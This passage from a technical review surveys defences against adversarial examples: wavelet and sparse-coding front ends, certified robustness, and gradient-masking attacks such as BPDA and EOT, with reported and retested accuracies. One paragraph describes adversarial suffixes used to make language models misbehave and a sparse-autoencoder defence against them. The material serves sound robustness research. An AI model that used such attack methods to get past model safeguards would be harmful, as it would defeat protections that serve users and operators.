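The typical size of each |ψₖᵀw| barely depends on N. If the ℓ1 norms of the atoms grow no faster than log N, the sum is therefore at most K · polylog(N), where polylog(N) is some power of log N. The attack then shrinks by a factor of order K · polylog(N)/N. The theorem also requires that the weights stay bounded and that the largest entry of each atom shrinks towards zero as N grows.

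Localising the atoms makes a large difference. If they spread over the whole image, P(w) spreads over all N pixels, and for normally distributed weights its ℓ1 norm is about √(K/N) times that of w. At ρ = 2% this is 14%, seven times worse than K/N.

### Do trained classifiers fit the assumptions?

Wavelet atoms satisfy the theory's assumptions only partly. A full wavelet transform includes atoms as large as the image, with ℓ1 norms of about √N, far above log N. These atoms matter because an image's largest coefficients tend to belong to them. Stopping the transform at a finer scale removes them, but smooth areas then need more coefficients. The smallest atoms violate a different assumption, that entries shrink as N grows. This is less serious because the assumption is used only to justify a normal approximation, which standard bounds for sums of bounded random variables could replace.

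The assumption of random weights is a bigger problem, because training makes the weights depend on the images. Here the defender trains on images that the front end has already processed. The weights of a linear SVM are a weighted sum of training images, so they contain only atoms that survive in at least one training image. If all images shared the same support, the weights would lie entirely in the space of the surviving atoms, P(w) would equal w, and the front end would remove nothing from an informed attack. The front end could then help only if retraining made the weights smaller relative to the scores, as with PCA.

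Real digits have different supports, so their case lies somewhere between this one and the random model. Measuring ‖P(w)‖₁/‖w‖₁ for trained classifiers would show where. Accuracy figures alone can't separate the effect of the projection from that of retraining. The theorems explain why few, localised atoms should help, but they don't predict how much a trained classifier gains. They also average over random classifiers, so they don't certify robustness for any particular image.

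### From linear classifiers to networks

A ReLU unit with weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ is on when wᵢᵀx − bᵢ is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues write its output as

y(x) = w_eq(x)ᵀx − b_eq(x),

where w_eq(x) and b_eq(x) combine the weights and biases of the units that are on. An attack e changes the output by

w_eq(x + e)ᵀe + [(w_eq(x + e) − w_eq(x))ᵀx − (b_eq(x + e) − b_eq(x))].

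The bracket is zero unless some unit switches. If few units switch, the term before the bracket dominates, and the results for linear classifiers apply with w_eq in place of w. For ten classes, the same reasoning applies to the difference between each wrong class's raw score and the right class's raw score.

A unit cannot switch as long as |wᵢᵀx − bᵢ| is larger than |wᵢᵀe|. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that nearly all units meet this condition when N is large and the attacker takes small steps of size δ. The proof requires δ to stay below |bᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖₁ by a fixed margin, which is a very strong assumption, although they describe their assumptions as mild. Since ‖wᵢ‖₁ grows in proportion to N under their random model, the bias must too. But they scale images to length 1, so wᵢᵀx stays roughly the same size as N grows. Such a unit would be on for practically every image or off for practically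 every image, and a network of such units would be no more capable than a linear classifier.

Their measurements are better evidence. In a network trained on MNIST, only a small percentage of ReLUs switched in each step of size 0.01. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 needs at least 20 such steps to use it up, and the switches can accumulate. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that an attacker may do better by flipping many units at once, for instance by starting from a random point as PGD does. PGD was the strongest attack they tried.

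### Results on MNIST

All budgets in this part are ℓ∞ budgets for pixel values between 0 and 1.

The first test used a linear SVM to tell 3s from 7s. Its clean accuracy was 98.64%, and an attack with ε = 0.1 reduced this to 0.25%. With a front end at ρ = 2%, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured accuracies of 98.37% against the unaware attacker and 95.37% against the informed one. The protection hardly depended on keeping the front end secret, unlike PCA's. The PCA test used a different norm and task, so the comparison is loose.

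The harder test used all ten digits and a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The front end kept 27 coefficients (ρ = 3.5%), and the budget was 0.2. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | No defence | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 98.97% |
| FGSM, one step | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Locally linear, one step | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| FGSM, many steps | 6.34% | 74.97% |
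| Locally linear, many steps | 7.36% | 74.38% |
| FGSM, many steps with momentum | 6.99% | 73.55% |
| PGD, 100 random restarts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

The paper introduces the locally linear attack, which computes the best change towards each of the nine wrong classes separately and uses the most damaging one. FGSM instead follows the gradient of the training loss, which mixes the scores of all ten classes. With a single step, the locally linear attack is clearly stronger than FGSM.

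The front end raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 5% to 61%, but testing with only one-step FGSM would have given 85%. Such figures can become outdated when stronger attacks appear. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, an earlier workshop paper by the same four researchers (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), reported 84.04% for the same kind of network under the strongest attack they then used, at a larger budget of 0.25 and with a different wavelet.

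PGD with 100 random restarts lowered the defended network's accuracy by 12.5 points more than the best single-run attack did. The undefended network lost just over one more point, but its accuracy was already near zero. Adding steps barely helped the attack, with accuracy under many-step FGSM falling only from 75.13% at 100 steps to 74.97% at 1,000. Single runs against the front end must often have stopped at poor solutions. The measured 61.04% is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better search could lower it further.

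The attacker also has to decide how to compute gradients through the front end, since the set of K largest coefficients changes abruptly. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried three methods and reported the most damaging one for each attack. Under PGD, accuracy was 64.62% when the attack treated the front end as passing the image through unchanged (a simple form of BPDA), 65.48% when it projected gradients onto the atoms kept for the input, and 61.04% when it repeatedly updated its estimate of which atoms are kept. An attacker who runs all three and uses whichever succeeds on each image would do at least as well as the best single method.

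Updating the support matters because an attack built for the clean image's atoms may target the wrong space once the support has changed. In the tests on linear classifiers, with large budgets or a large K, the informed attack without updates did less damage than the unaware one. In the doctoral thesis *Signal Models for Robust Deep Learning*, Gopalakrishnan (2020) considers this case of little practical interest, because a large K gives little protection anyway and large changes are visible. But updating the support changed the PGD results by more than four points at the thesis's own preferred settings, which suggests otherwise. A visible change also still counts as adversarial if a person would read the same digit.

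### Other budgets and norms

With the same network, adversarial training did better at every budget, and its clean accuracy was also slightly higher.

| ℓ∞ budget | Front end | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.18% | 95.83% |
| 0.2 | 61.04% | 92.95% |
| 0.3 | 13.15% | 90.57% |

The front end's accuracy falls as the attack budget grows, roughly as the theory predicts, because a larger budget makes both the support condition and the linear approximation less reliable. Its advantage is that it saves computation, since the defender does not have to attack the network during training.

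Adding the front end to adversarial training did not help when the training and attack budgets matched. At ε = 0.2, it lowered accuracy from 92.95% to 80.07%. It did help when the attack budget exceeded the training budget. A network trained at ε = 0.1 and attacked at ε = 0.2 kept 35.65% accuracy without the front end and 69.04% with it. This could be useful, as a defender rarely knows the attacker's budget.

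Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also ran the C&W attack, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. It reduced accuracy to 0.92%, so nearly every digit still has an adversarial example. But in 94.18% of cases at least one pixel changed by more than 0.2, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, so most of these examples don't contradict the 61.04% figure. They don't support it either, because C&W minimises the ℓ2 size of the change rather than its largest entry.

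The difference in norm also matters when comparing these results with Carlini and Wagner's finding that PCA gave a convolutional network no extra robustness. They measured ℓ2 distances, while the wavelet front end's gains are in ℓ∞ and the theory behind it is specific to that norm. Other researchers have built a defence against ℓ0 attacks using sparse Fourier coefficients.

### Choosing the basis and K

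Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that keeping between 1% and 5% of the coefficients worked best on MNIST. Clean accuracy fell only slightly within this range. The convolutional network lost 0.34 percentage points, and a small two-layer network for 3s and 7s lost 0.05. In the first experiments by Marzi and colleagues, the front end raised the linear classifier's clean accuracy from 98.20% to 98.59%.

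The first two papers used the Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau 9/7 wavelet, whose atoms are not orthogonal to one another, although the theorems assume that they are. Later experiments used orthogonal wavelets, Daubechies-5 for pairs of digits and Coiflet-1 for all ten digits.

MNIST suits this defence unusually well. A digit is a few bright strokes on an empty background, so a few coefficients can describe it, and the classes remain easy to tell apart after the front end removes 97% of the coefficients. Most pixels are also close to black or white, so rounding each one to 0 or 1 would undo most changes smaller than 0.5. Robustness at ε = 0.2 is therefore a modest achievement on this dataset.

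The results on CIFAR-10, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues added in a later revision, are much weaker. They split each image into a brightness channel and two colour channels, then kept 3.5% of the wavelet coefficients in the brightness channel and 1% in each colour channel, or about 56 of 3,072 in total. The classifier was a 32-layer network, and the ℓ∞ budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

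| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11% | 11.32% |
| Front end | 62.30% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training | 88.63% | 66.82% |
| Both, with a milder front end | 88.02% | 67.21% |

The front end alone lowers clean accuracy by 29 points, because 56 coefficients are far too few to represent a photograph. Adversarial training has higher accuracy under attack than the front end alone has on clean images. In the combined defence, the front end keeps 50% of the brightness coefficients and 25% of the colour ones, so by the K/N rule it would still let through a third of an attack designed without knowledge of it. The combined defence gains 0.39 points over adversarial training alone, which is only 39 of the 10,000 test images, so another training run might reverse the gain.

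Gopalakrishnan and colleagues conclude that sparse projections alone are not enough to defend against large perturbations. They regard the wavelet basis as a first guess, even for MNIST, and expect a set of more than N atoms learned from data to do better.

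## Using learned dictionaries and coarse codes

The wavelet front end lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 29 points, largely because its atoms fit photographs badly. A wavelet basis for N numbers has exactly N atoms, and their shapes don't depend on the data. An edge at an odd angle, or one that falls between two positions on the wavelet grid, doesn't match any single atom, so it spreads over many medium-sized coefficients. Keeping all of these coefficients lets more of the attack through, but dropping them blurs the picture.

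One remedy is to learn the atoms from images and to use many more of them. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the input has numbers. With more atoms to choose from, a few are more likely to fit a given piece of image closely. An important drawback is that the atoms can no longer all be perpendicular.

### Learning the atoms

Bakiskan and colleagues published two versions of a front end built this way. The first, in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020), cuts each CIFAR-10 image into overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels, with a new patch every two pixels. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 patches of 48 numbers each. The dictionary has 500 atoms, about ten times the count of numbers in a patch.

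To learn the dictionary D, whose columns are the atoms, the defender solves

min over D and all αₚ of Σₚ ( ½‖xₚ − Dαₚ‖₂² + λ‖αₚ‖₁ ), with every atom of length 1.

Here xₚ is a patch and αₚ is its code, the list of weights that rebuilds it from the atoms. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the size of the code, and because it uses the ℓ1 norm, it drives most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ gives sparser codes and less accurate reconstructions. Without the limit on the atoms' length, scaling up the atoms and shrinking the codes to match could make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction. The problem is hard to solve for D and the codes jointly but convex in each separately, so the algorithm alternates between them, updating one while holding the other fixed. Training needs only clean images, without labels.

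### From a patch to a few signs

The front end then uses the dictionary in an unusual way. It ignores the codes from training and makes no attempt to rebuild each patch. For every patch, it

1. computes the projection dᵀx onto each atom d,
2. keeps the T projections with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero,
3. sets to zero any survivor smaller in size than β · ε‖d‖₁,
4. replaces each remaining value by its sign.

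A small convolutional network, the decoder, turns the resulting grid of +1s, −1s and zeros into an array the size of the original image. An ordinary classifier then labels this array. The defender trains the decoder and classifier together on clean, labelled images. The 2020 version also multiplies each sign by ‖d‖₁, a scaling that the decoder could learn.

The threshold in step 3 comes from the bound used for wavelets. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move a projection by at most ε‖d‖₁. For an atom with ‖d‖₁ = 5, the usual budget of 8/255, and β = 3 (the value used in 2020), the attacker can move the projection by up to 0.16, and the threshold is 0.47.

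| Clean projection | Range the attacker can reach | Output when clean | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.96 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.56 | 0 | 0 or +1 |

The first projection survives and the second becomes zero, whatever the attacker does to them. The third is close enough to the threshold for the attacker to switch it on. No attack can turn a +1 into a −1, because that would require shifting the projection by at least 0.94. With any β above 1, the attacker also cannot create a non-zero output from a projection that was zero. All this assumes that the atom stays in the top T, but the attacker can also push it out by raising its competitors.

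Bakiskan (2022) explains in his dissertation, *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, that a threshold alone is not enough because a front end that passes on the values of its large coefficients also passes on the attacker's change to them. In the example, the classifier would receive 0.96 instead of 0.80, which includes the full change of 0.16. This change is the P(e) that got through the wavelet front end. If the front end keeps only the sign, 0.80 and 0.96 give the same output.

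The same dissertation proves that if a filter w produces clean outputs in clusters more than 2ε‖w‖₁ apart, rounding each output to its cluster removes every permitted perturbation. Bakiskan and his co-workers trained filters to produce such clusters by penalising outputs near the rounding thresholds. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 70.8%, compared with 86.7% for adversarial training. The wavelet front end had reached 13.15% at that budget, though against an attack with more restarts. But the learned filters looked much like single pixels, so the method was more or less rounding the pixels of black-and-white digits, which undoes small changes. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 74.1% for adversarial training. Photographs don't cluster as well, and the difficulty of learning such filters for them led the group to the overcomplete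 dictionary.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The 2021 version by Bakiskan and colleagues keeps T = 15 projections per patch. Its clean accuracy was 85.45%, about 23 points higher than the wavelet front end's. The table compares its accuracy under attack with that of a network adversarially trained for the ℓ∞ norm.

| Norm and budget | Sparse coding front end | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 37.33% | 43.27% |
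| ℓ2, 0.6 | 60.47% | 52.09% |
| ℓ1, 30 | 47.13% | 19.98% |

The front end is less robust than the adversarially trained network in the norm that network was trained for, but more robust in the other two, by a wide margin in ℓ1. Some of that margin reflects the choice of baseline, since a network trained on ℓ1 attacks would be a stronger one. The front end is still attractive for a defender who doesn't know which norm to expect.

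Finding an attack that lowered accuracy to 37.33% took considerable effort. PGD with 10 random restarts left the front end at 46.89%, which would have put it ahead of adversarial training. With 100 restarts, accuracy fell to 38.43%. Changing how the attack computes gradients lowered it by about one more percentage point. Ordinarily, only the 15 surviving projections pass a gradient back, so the gradient carries no information about the atoms that just missed selection. Letting gradients flow through the top 30 projections lets the attack find which of those atoms it could bring into the selection.

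Using ten times as many restarts lowered the defence's accuracy by 8.5 points, so single runs of the attack must often have stopped at poor solutions, as they had against the wavelet front end. The 37.33% is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the same caution applies to the ℓ2 and ℓ1 figures.

### What the earlier version gave away

The 2020 version took the top 50 projections per patch and randomly dropped each with a probability of 95%, leaving an average of 2.5. This was meant to train the decoder to work with missing atoms, and an atom promoted by the attacker would usually be dropped. To attack the defence, Bakiskan and colleagues averaged gradients over 40 random runs and replaced the sign step with a smooth function, a form of BPDA. Accuracy under this direct attack was 61.28%.

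A less direct attack was far more effective, cutting the real system's accuracy to 39.53%. The attacker keeps the encoder, trains a new decoder to reproduce the original image, puts a classifier behind it, and attacks this substitute as if the encoder and decoder passed the image through unchanged. Even images made to attack an adversarially trained network, with no knowledge of the front end, cut accuracy to 57.76%. An attack with full access should do at least as well as either of these, so gradient masking must have left it with poor gradients.

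The group also removed one component at a time and repeated the attacks.

| Version | Clean | Direct attack | Attack via the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without threshold and signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without top-T selection | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

The threshold and sign steps seem to add 23 points under the direct attack but add less than two under the stronger one, so most of their apparent benefit came from obstructing gradients. The argument about riding perturbations is still sound, but an attacker who cannot alter the surviving values can try to change which atoms survive, and the substitute attack did so in more patches. Choosing the top T adds much more, about 16 points when each version is tested with whichever attack is stronger against it.

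The defence did not need randomness. A version that always kept the single largest projection scored 39.42% under the substitute attack, practically the same as the full design, and the 2021 front end dropped the random step. These ablations used the older design, so the exact contributions may differ in the newer one.

### Later tests and follow-ups

No other group appears to have published a retest of the 2021 front end. An independent test matters because designers often test their own defences too leniently. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. Bakiskan and colleagues clearly made a serious attempt to break their own front end, as did some of the teams whose defences were later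 broken.

The closest outside evidence concerns a different sparse coding layer. In *LCANets*, Teti and colleagues (2022) put a layer at the front of a convolutional network in which artificial neurons charge up when they match the input and inhibit their active neighbours until only a few remain on. In presenting the work, Teti noted that earlier tests of sparse coding defences had used attackers with little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. PGD with full knowledge of the layer defeated the new networks on a video dataset of human actions, although they had been competitive under an attack that could only query them. On CIFAR-10, however, adding the layer to an adversarially trained network increased its robustness. The layer has no sign step and no threshold tied to ε, so its failure doesn't settle whether the 2021 front end would also fail, but it does suggest that sparsity by itself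 offers little protection against an informed attacker. Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this weakness in *LCANETS++*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers, and place sparse coding in several layers of an audio classifier.

*Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow, 2022), from the Santa Barbara group, moved sparsity into the classifier by changing the first six blocks of VGG-16, a standard network. An extra training term rewards the strongest 10% of filters at each location and penalises the rest. Each block then divides its outputs by their average, so that strong ones suppress weak ones, and keeps only the top 20%, much as the k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 10.4% to 21.5%, while clean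 accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.3%. Accuracy under random noise rose much more, from 26.6% to 64.0%. The AutoAttack result is still far below the 66.82% that adversarial training reached at the same ℓ∞ budget in the wavelet experiments, although those used a different network and attack.

### A guarantee from sparse coding

None of these systems comes with a certificate. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, derive one for a simpler model, in which a linear classifier acts directly on a sparse code. For an input x, the code is the z that minimises

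½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁,

the same objective as before, now with D fixed. "Supervised" means that training adjusts D and the classifier together to get the labels right. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed that the data really are sparse combinations of the atoms. Sulam and colleagues replace that assumption with a quantity that one can measure on each image, the encoder gap.

The residual r = x − Dz is the part of the input that the code does not reconstruct. At the minimum, |dᵢᵀr| = λ for every atom in use and |dᵢᵀr| ≤ λ for every other atom, so λ − |dᵢᵀr| measures how far an atom is from entering the code. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)-th smallest of these distances. If it is large, all but s atoms are far from entering. The gap is large when a few atoms reconstruct the image well.

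How far the code moves also depends on how much the atoms overlap. The constant ηₛ measures this overlap and is the smallest number for which ‖Dz‖₂² stays between (1 − ηₛ)‖z‖₂² and (1 + ηₛ)‖z‖₂² for every code z with s non-zero entries. If the atoms are perpendicular, ηₛ = 0. If an attacker changes the input by at most ν in ℓ2 norm and τₛ > 2ν, the code moves by at most ν/√(1 − ηₛ).

The certificate follows from this. Let ρ be the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and let c be the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. The label cannot change as long as

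ν ≤ min( τₛ/2 , ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c ).

The first limit stops new atoms from entering the code, and the second stops the code from moving far enough to use up the margin. A linear encoder has no code to rearrange, so the first limit disappears. For a linear classifier u behind a sparse PCA projection W, Steunou and colleagues derive an exact radius, which is the margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks or by ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks.

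Computing ηₛ exactly is generally intractable, so Sulam and colleagues bound it using the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest overlap |dᵢᵀdⱼ| between two different atoms. The simplest bound is ηₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ, and a tighter one sums each atom's largest overlaps. During training, they add a penalty that pushes the atoms closer to perpendicular.

They tested the certificate on 200 MNIST digits with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3. Since τₛ is at most λ, the certified ℓ2 radius is at most λ/2, or 0.10 and 0.15 respectively, for inputs that the theory limits to length 1. Within that range, the share of digits both correctly classified and certified was comparable to that of randomised smoothing. The new certificate is also deterministic and requires much less computation. A larger λ raises the maximum certifiable radius but makes the codes coarser, which lowers accuracy.

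It is doubtful that this would extend well to photographs. The MNIST dictionary had 256 atoms for 784 pixels, so it was not overcomplete and its atoms could be nearly perpendicular. The 2020 front end had 500 atoms in 48 dimensions, and any 500 atoms of length 1 in that space must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.137. With nine or more atoms in use, (s − 1)μ therefore exceeds 1 and the bound gives no radius. The tighter bound also fails well before 15 atoms are in use.

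Sulam and colleagues also bound the gap between robust error on training data and on new data, roughly by √((d + 1)p/m) for d input dimensions, p atoms and m training images. For this MNIST model, with 60,000 training images, the formula gives about 1.8 times the largest possible loss, so this bound too is uninformative at that scale.

### When the code is less stable than the pixels

Luther and Seung (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*. They learned 784 atoms from MNIST using only reconstruction and sparsity, changed digits by tiny amounts, and measured how far the code moved relative to the pixels. Random noise moved it least. Blending a digit towards a different image moved it more, and slightly warping the digit moved it most, even though warping doesn't change which digit it is. The hidden layer of an ordinary network trained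 to recognise digits behaved as one would want, responding less to warping than to blending.

Overlap between atoms explains the sensitivity. Suppose that two active atoms d₁ and d₂ overlap by c = d₁ᵀd₂, and change the image by a small amount t(d₁ − d₂). The atoms nearly cancel, so the change to the image has a length of only t√(2 − 2c). The code must still add t to one weight and subtract t from the other, a change of length t√2. The ratio is

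1/√(1 − c),

which grows without limit as the atoms become alike. In the MNIST dictionary, similar atoms were often shifted copies of the same stroke, so their difference resembled a small displacement of the stroke.

Combinations of many atoms can cancel more completely than pairs. For one digit with 122 active atoms, no two atoms overlapped by more than about 0.6, so changing a pair could move the code at most about 1.6 times as far as the image. But some combination of all 122 nearly cancelled, and a change in that direction moved the code 6.33 times as far as the image.

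This agrees with the stability result of Sulam and colleagues. Their bound on the code's movement, ν/√(1 − ηₛ), is the same formula with ηₛ in place of c. A ratio of 6.33 means ηₛ is at least 0.975 for that dictionary. If the margin and weights were the same, the second limit in the certificate would shrink to at most 16% of its value for perpendicular atoms. Sulam and colleagues get useful guarantees because they train their dictionary for low coherence, which Luther and Seung did not do. Luther and Seung mention a coherence penalty as a possible remedy but expect it to work less well for large dictionaries.

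A classifier can be stable even when its input code is sensitive. With enough labelled examples, a linear classifier can learn to give little weight to the combinations that change most. In Luther and Seung's tests, a linear classifier did better on sparse codes than on pixels when labels were plentiful and worse when they were scarce. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares codes directly and cannot reweight them, always did worse on sparse codes. Attacks made for an ordinary network affect a sparse code much as noise does, and sparse codes handle noise best. That would explain why sparse coding looked so strong in early tests with uninformed attackers. An informed attacker can instead target the directions with the highest ratios, which fits what Teti and colleagues found.

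The front end of Bakiskan and colleagues avoids this amplification because it uses plain projections dᵀx, each of which moves by at most ε‖d‖₁ however much the atoms overlap. Overlap probably still hurts it, because similar atoms have similar projections and a small change can swap one for another at the edge of the top 15.

One response to instability is to compute the codes differently. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) builds on the fact that an ordinary ReLU layer, which outputs ReLU(Bᵀx − λ), is a rough one-step solution to a sparse coding problem with non-negative weights. Solving each layer's problem properly makes that layer more stable, but the remaining error builds up from one layer to the next. The method therefore solves for all the layers at once, with later layers feeding back into earlier ones. Stability then depends on the coherence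 of one large dictionary assembled from the whole network, which connections that skip layers can lower. The method improved robustness on CIFAR-10.

### Sparse codes inside trained networks

Recent work has mostly turned from front ends to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn an overcomplete dictionary for another network's internal activations. Researchers use them mainly to interpret models, though some use them to detect attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) connects attacks to the problem of overlapping atoms. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the features interfere with one another. An attacker could exploit this interference to activate a feature that the image doesn't contain.

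Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so the study used a proxy. It trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the robust networks better, as one would expect if robust networks have less superposition. But adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and its activations might be easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

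*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) returns to using the sparse code as a defence, this time in language models. It inserts a sparse autoencoder at one layer, which passes a sparse reconstruction of the activations to the rest of the model, and tests the result with adversarial suffixes, strings of text added to a prompt to make the model misbehave. Suffixes made for the original model worked less often on the modified one, and less often still when the code was sparser. Inserting the autoencoder at an early layer gave the most protection but could disturb the model's normal behaviour, while middle layers gave the best balance and late layers hardly helped. These are transfer tests, however, and in the wavelet, PCA and LCANet experiments, attackers who accounted for the sparse step did more damage than those who didn't.

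## Attacking a classifier through its front end

An attacker who knows about a front end f needs the gradient of the whole pipeline, from the classifier's loss back to the original pixels. By the chain rule, this gradient is

∇ₓL(f(x)) = Jᵀ ∇ᵤL(u), with u = f(x),

where the matrix J holds the front end's derivatives, that is, how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. PCA causes no trouble, because J is then the fixed projection Π. Other front ends cause gradient masking because their derivatives are zero, misleading or random.

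### How selection, rounding and compression mislead an attack

A rounded value stays the same until the input crosses a threshold, and then it jumps, so its derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. The front end's Jacobian J is therefore zero, and so is the gradient of the whole pipeline. FGSM and PGD move each pixel by the sign of the gradient, so they leave the pixels unchanged. JPEG compression has the same effect, because it rewrites blocks of the image as sums of cosine waves and rounds the coefficients.

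Top-K selection makes the gradient misleading in a less obvious way. As long as the support stays the same, J is the projection onto the atoms that were kept, so the gradient is correct for very small changes but leaves out atoms that just missed selection. In the four-pixel example, the gradient had no component along ψ₃, the atom that broke the defence at ε = 0.26.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients. Operations such as rounding can "shatter" gradients. Gradients can also be random, because the defence makes random choices for each input, or they can shrink to nothing or blow up as they pass back through a very long computation. They examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness, without a proof, against an attacker with perfect knowledge.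 Seven depended on one of these effects, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other partly.

### A rounding example

Suppose a front end f rounds a single pixel x to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The classifier computes the score s = 0.6 − f(x) and labels the pixel "dark" if s is positive and "light" otherwise. The clean pixel is 0.55, and the attacker wants the label "light" while changing the pixel by at most ε = 0.1.

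The front end returns 0.5 for every x between 0.375 and 0.625, so the true slope of the score is zero there and a gradient attack stays where it starts. A random starting point within the budget lands beyond 0.625 only one time in eight. Suppose the attacker instead treats the front end as f(x) = x, but only when computing the slope. The slope is then −1, so raising x should lower the score. The attack below uses steps of 0.04.

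| x | f(x) | Score | True slope | Stand-in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.63 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0 | −1 |

The label flips after a change of 0.08. Without the front end, a change of just over 0.05 would have been enough. Rounding moved the boundary from 0.6 to 0.625, which gave this pixel a little real protection but took the same amount away from others. For example, a light pixel at 0.65 now has to fall by only 0.025 to become dark, instead of 0.05. Rounding also hid the slope on both sides of the boundary.

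### The attacker's remedies

The example uses BPDA, which *Obfuscated Gradients* introduced. The attacker runs the real front end forward to get u = f(x), computes the classifier's gradient at u, and backpropagates it through a smooth approximation of f. If f(x) is close to x, the identity can serve as the approximation, and the attacker applies ∇ᵤL(u) directly to x.

The forward pass has to use the real front end. An attacker who used the stand-in in both passes would stop just above 0.6 in the example, where the actual system still outputs "dark". In the experiments of Athalye and colleagues, such attacks were either useless or many times less effective. BPDA usually takes more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

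The stand-in can also follow the front end's structure more closely. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that record which thresholds the value exceeds. Its designers measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. An attack that replaced each bit's jump at its threshold with a ramp, on the backward pass only, cut this to 0%.

When a front end keeps only the top K coefficients, the attacker can let gradients flow through more than K of them, as Bakiskan and colleagues did, or keep re-estimating the support during the attack, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did.

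Randomness calls for averaging. If the front end makes a random choice r for each input, a gradient computed for one r is only valid for that r. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(f(x, r))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(x, rᵢ)).

One defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers considered it computationally impossible to attack many of these random choices at once, but an attack using EOT did so and reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0%. The gradients have to be averaged over the random choices at every step of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that one team had instead averaged the results of several complete attacks, each of which had followed poor gradients, and they consider this unlikely to help much.

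An attacker can also work without gradients. Score-based attacks query the system at nearby points and estimate the slope from the differences in score. In the rounding example, comparing the scores at 0.45 and 0.65 gives a slope of −1.25, but comparing those at 0.54 and 0.56 gives zero, so the points have to be far enough apart to straddle a jump. Decision-based attacks use only the final label. Transferring an attack from a substitute model uses fewer resources but is less effective. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

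These methods can require a lot of computation, but that doesn't make the defence robust. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences based on image compression, likewise warns against mistaking hard-to-compute gradients for robustness.

### What the retests found

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested JPEG compression and proposed two other ways to clean an image. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN (2018) replace the input with a similar image that fits a generative model of natural images. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) repairs images with a sparse Fourier transform. K-winners-take-all sets most units in each layer of the classifier to zero, and ME-Net deletes random pixels and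 fills them in again. The table compares the accuracy the designers reported with the results of later attacks.

| Defence | Data and budget | Designers' result | Retest | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 change of 1% | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
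| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | over 95% | 55% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Sparse Fourier transform | MNIST, ℓ0 | 77.7% with 55 pixels changed | 14.8 pixels (median) fool it | Tramèr and colleagues |
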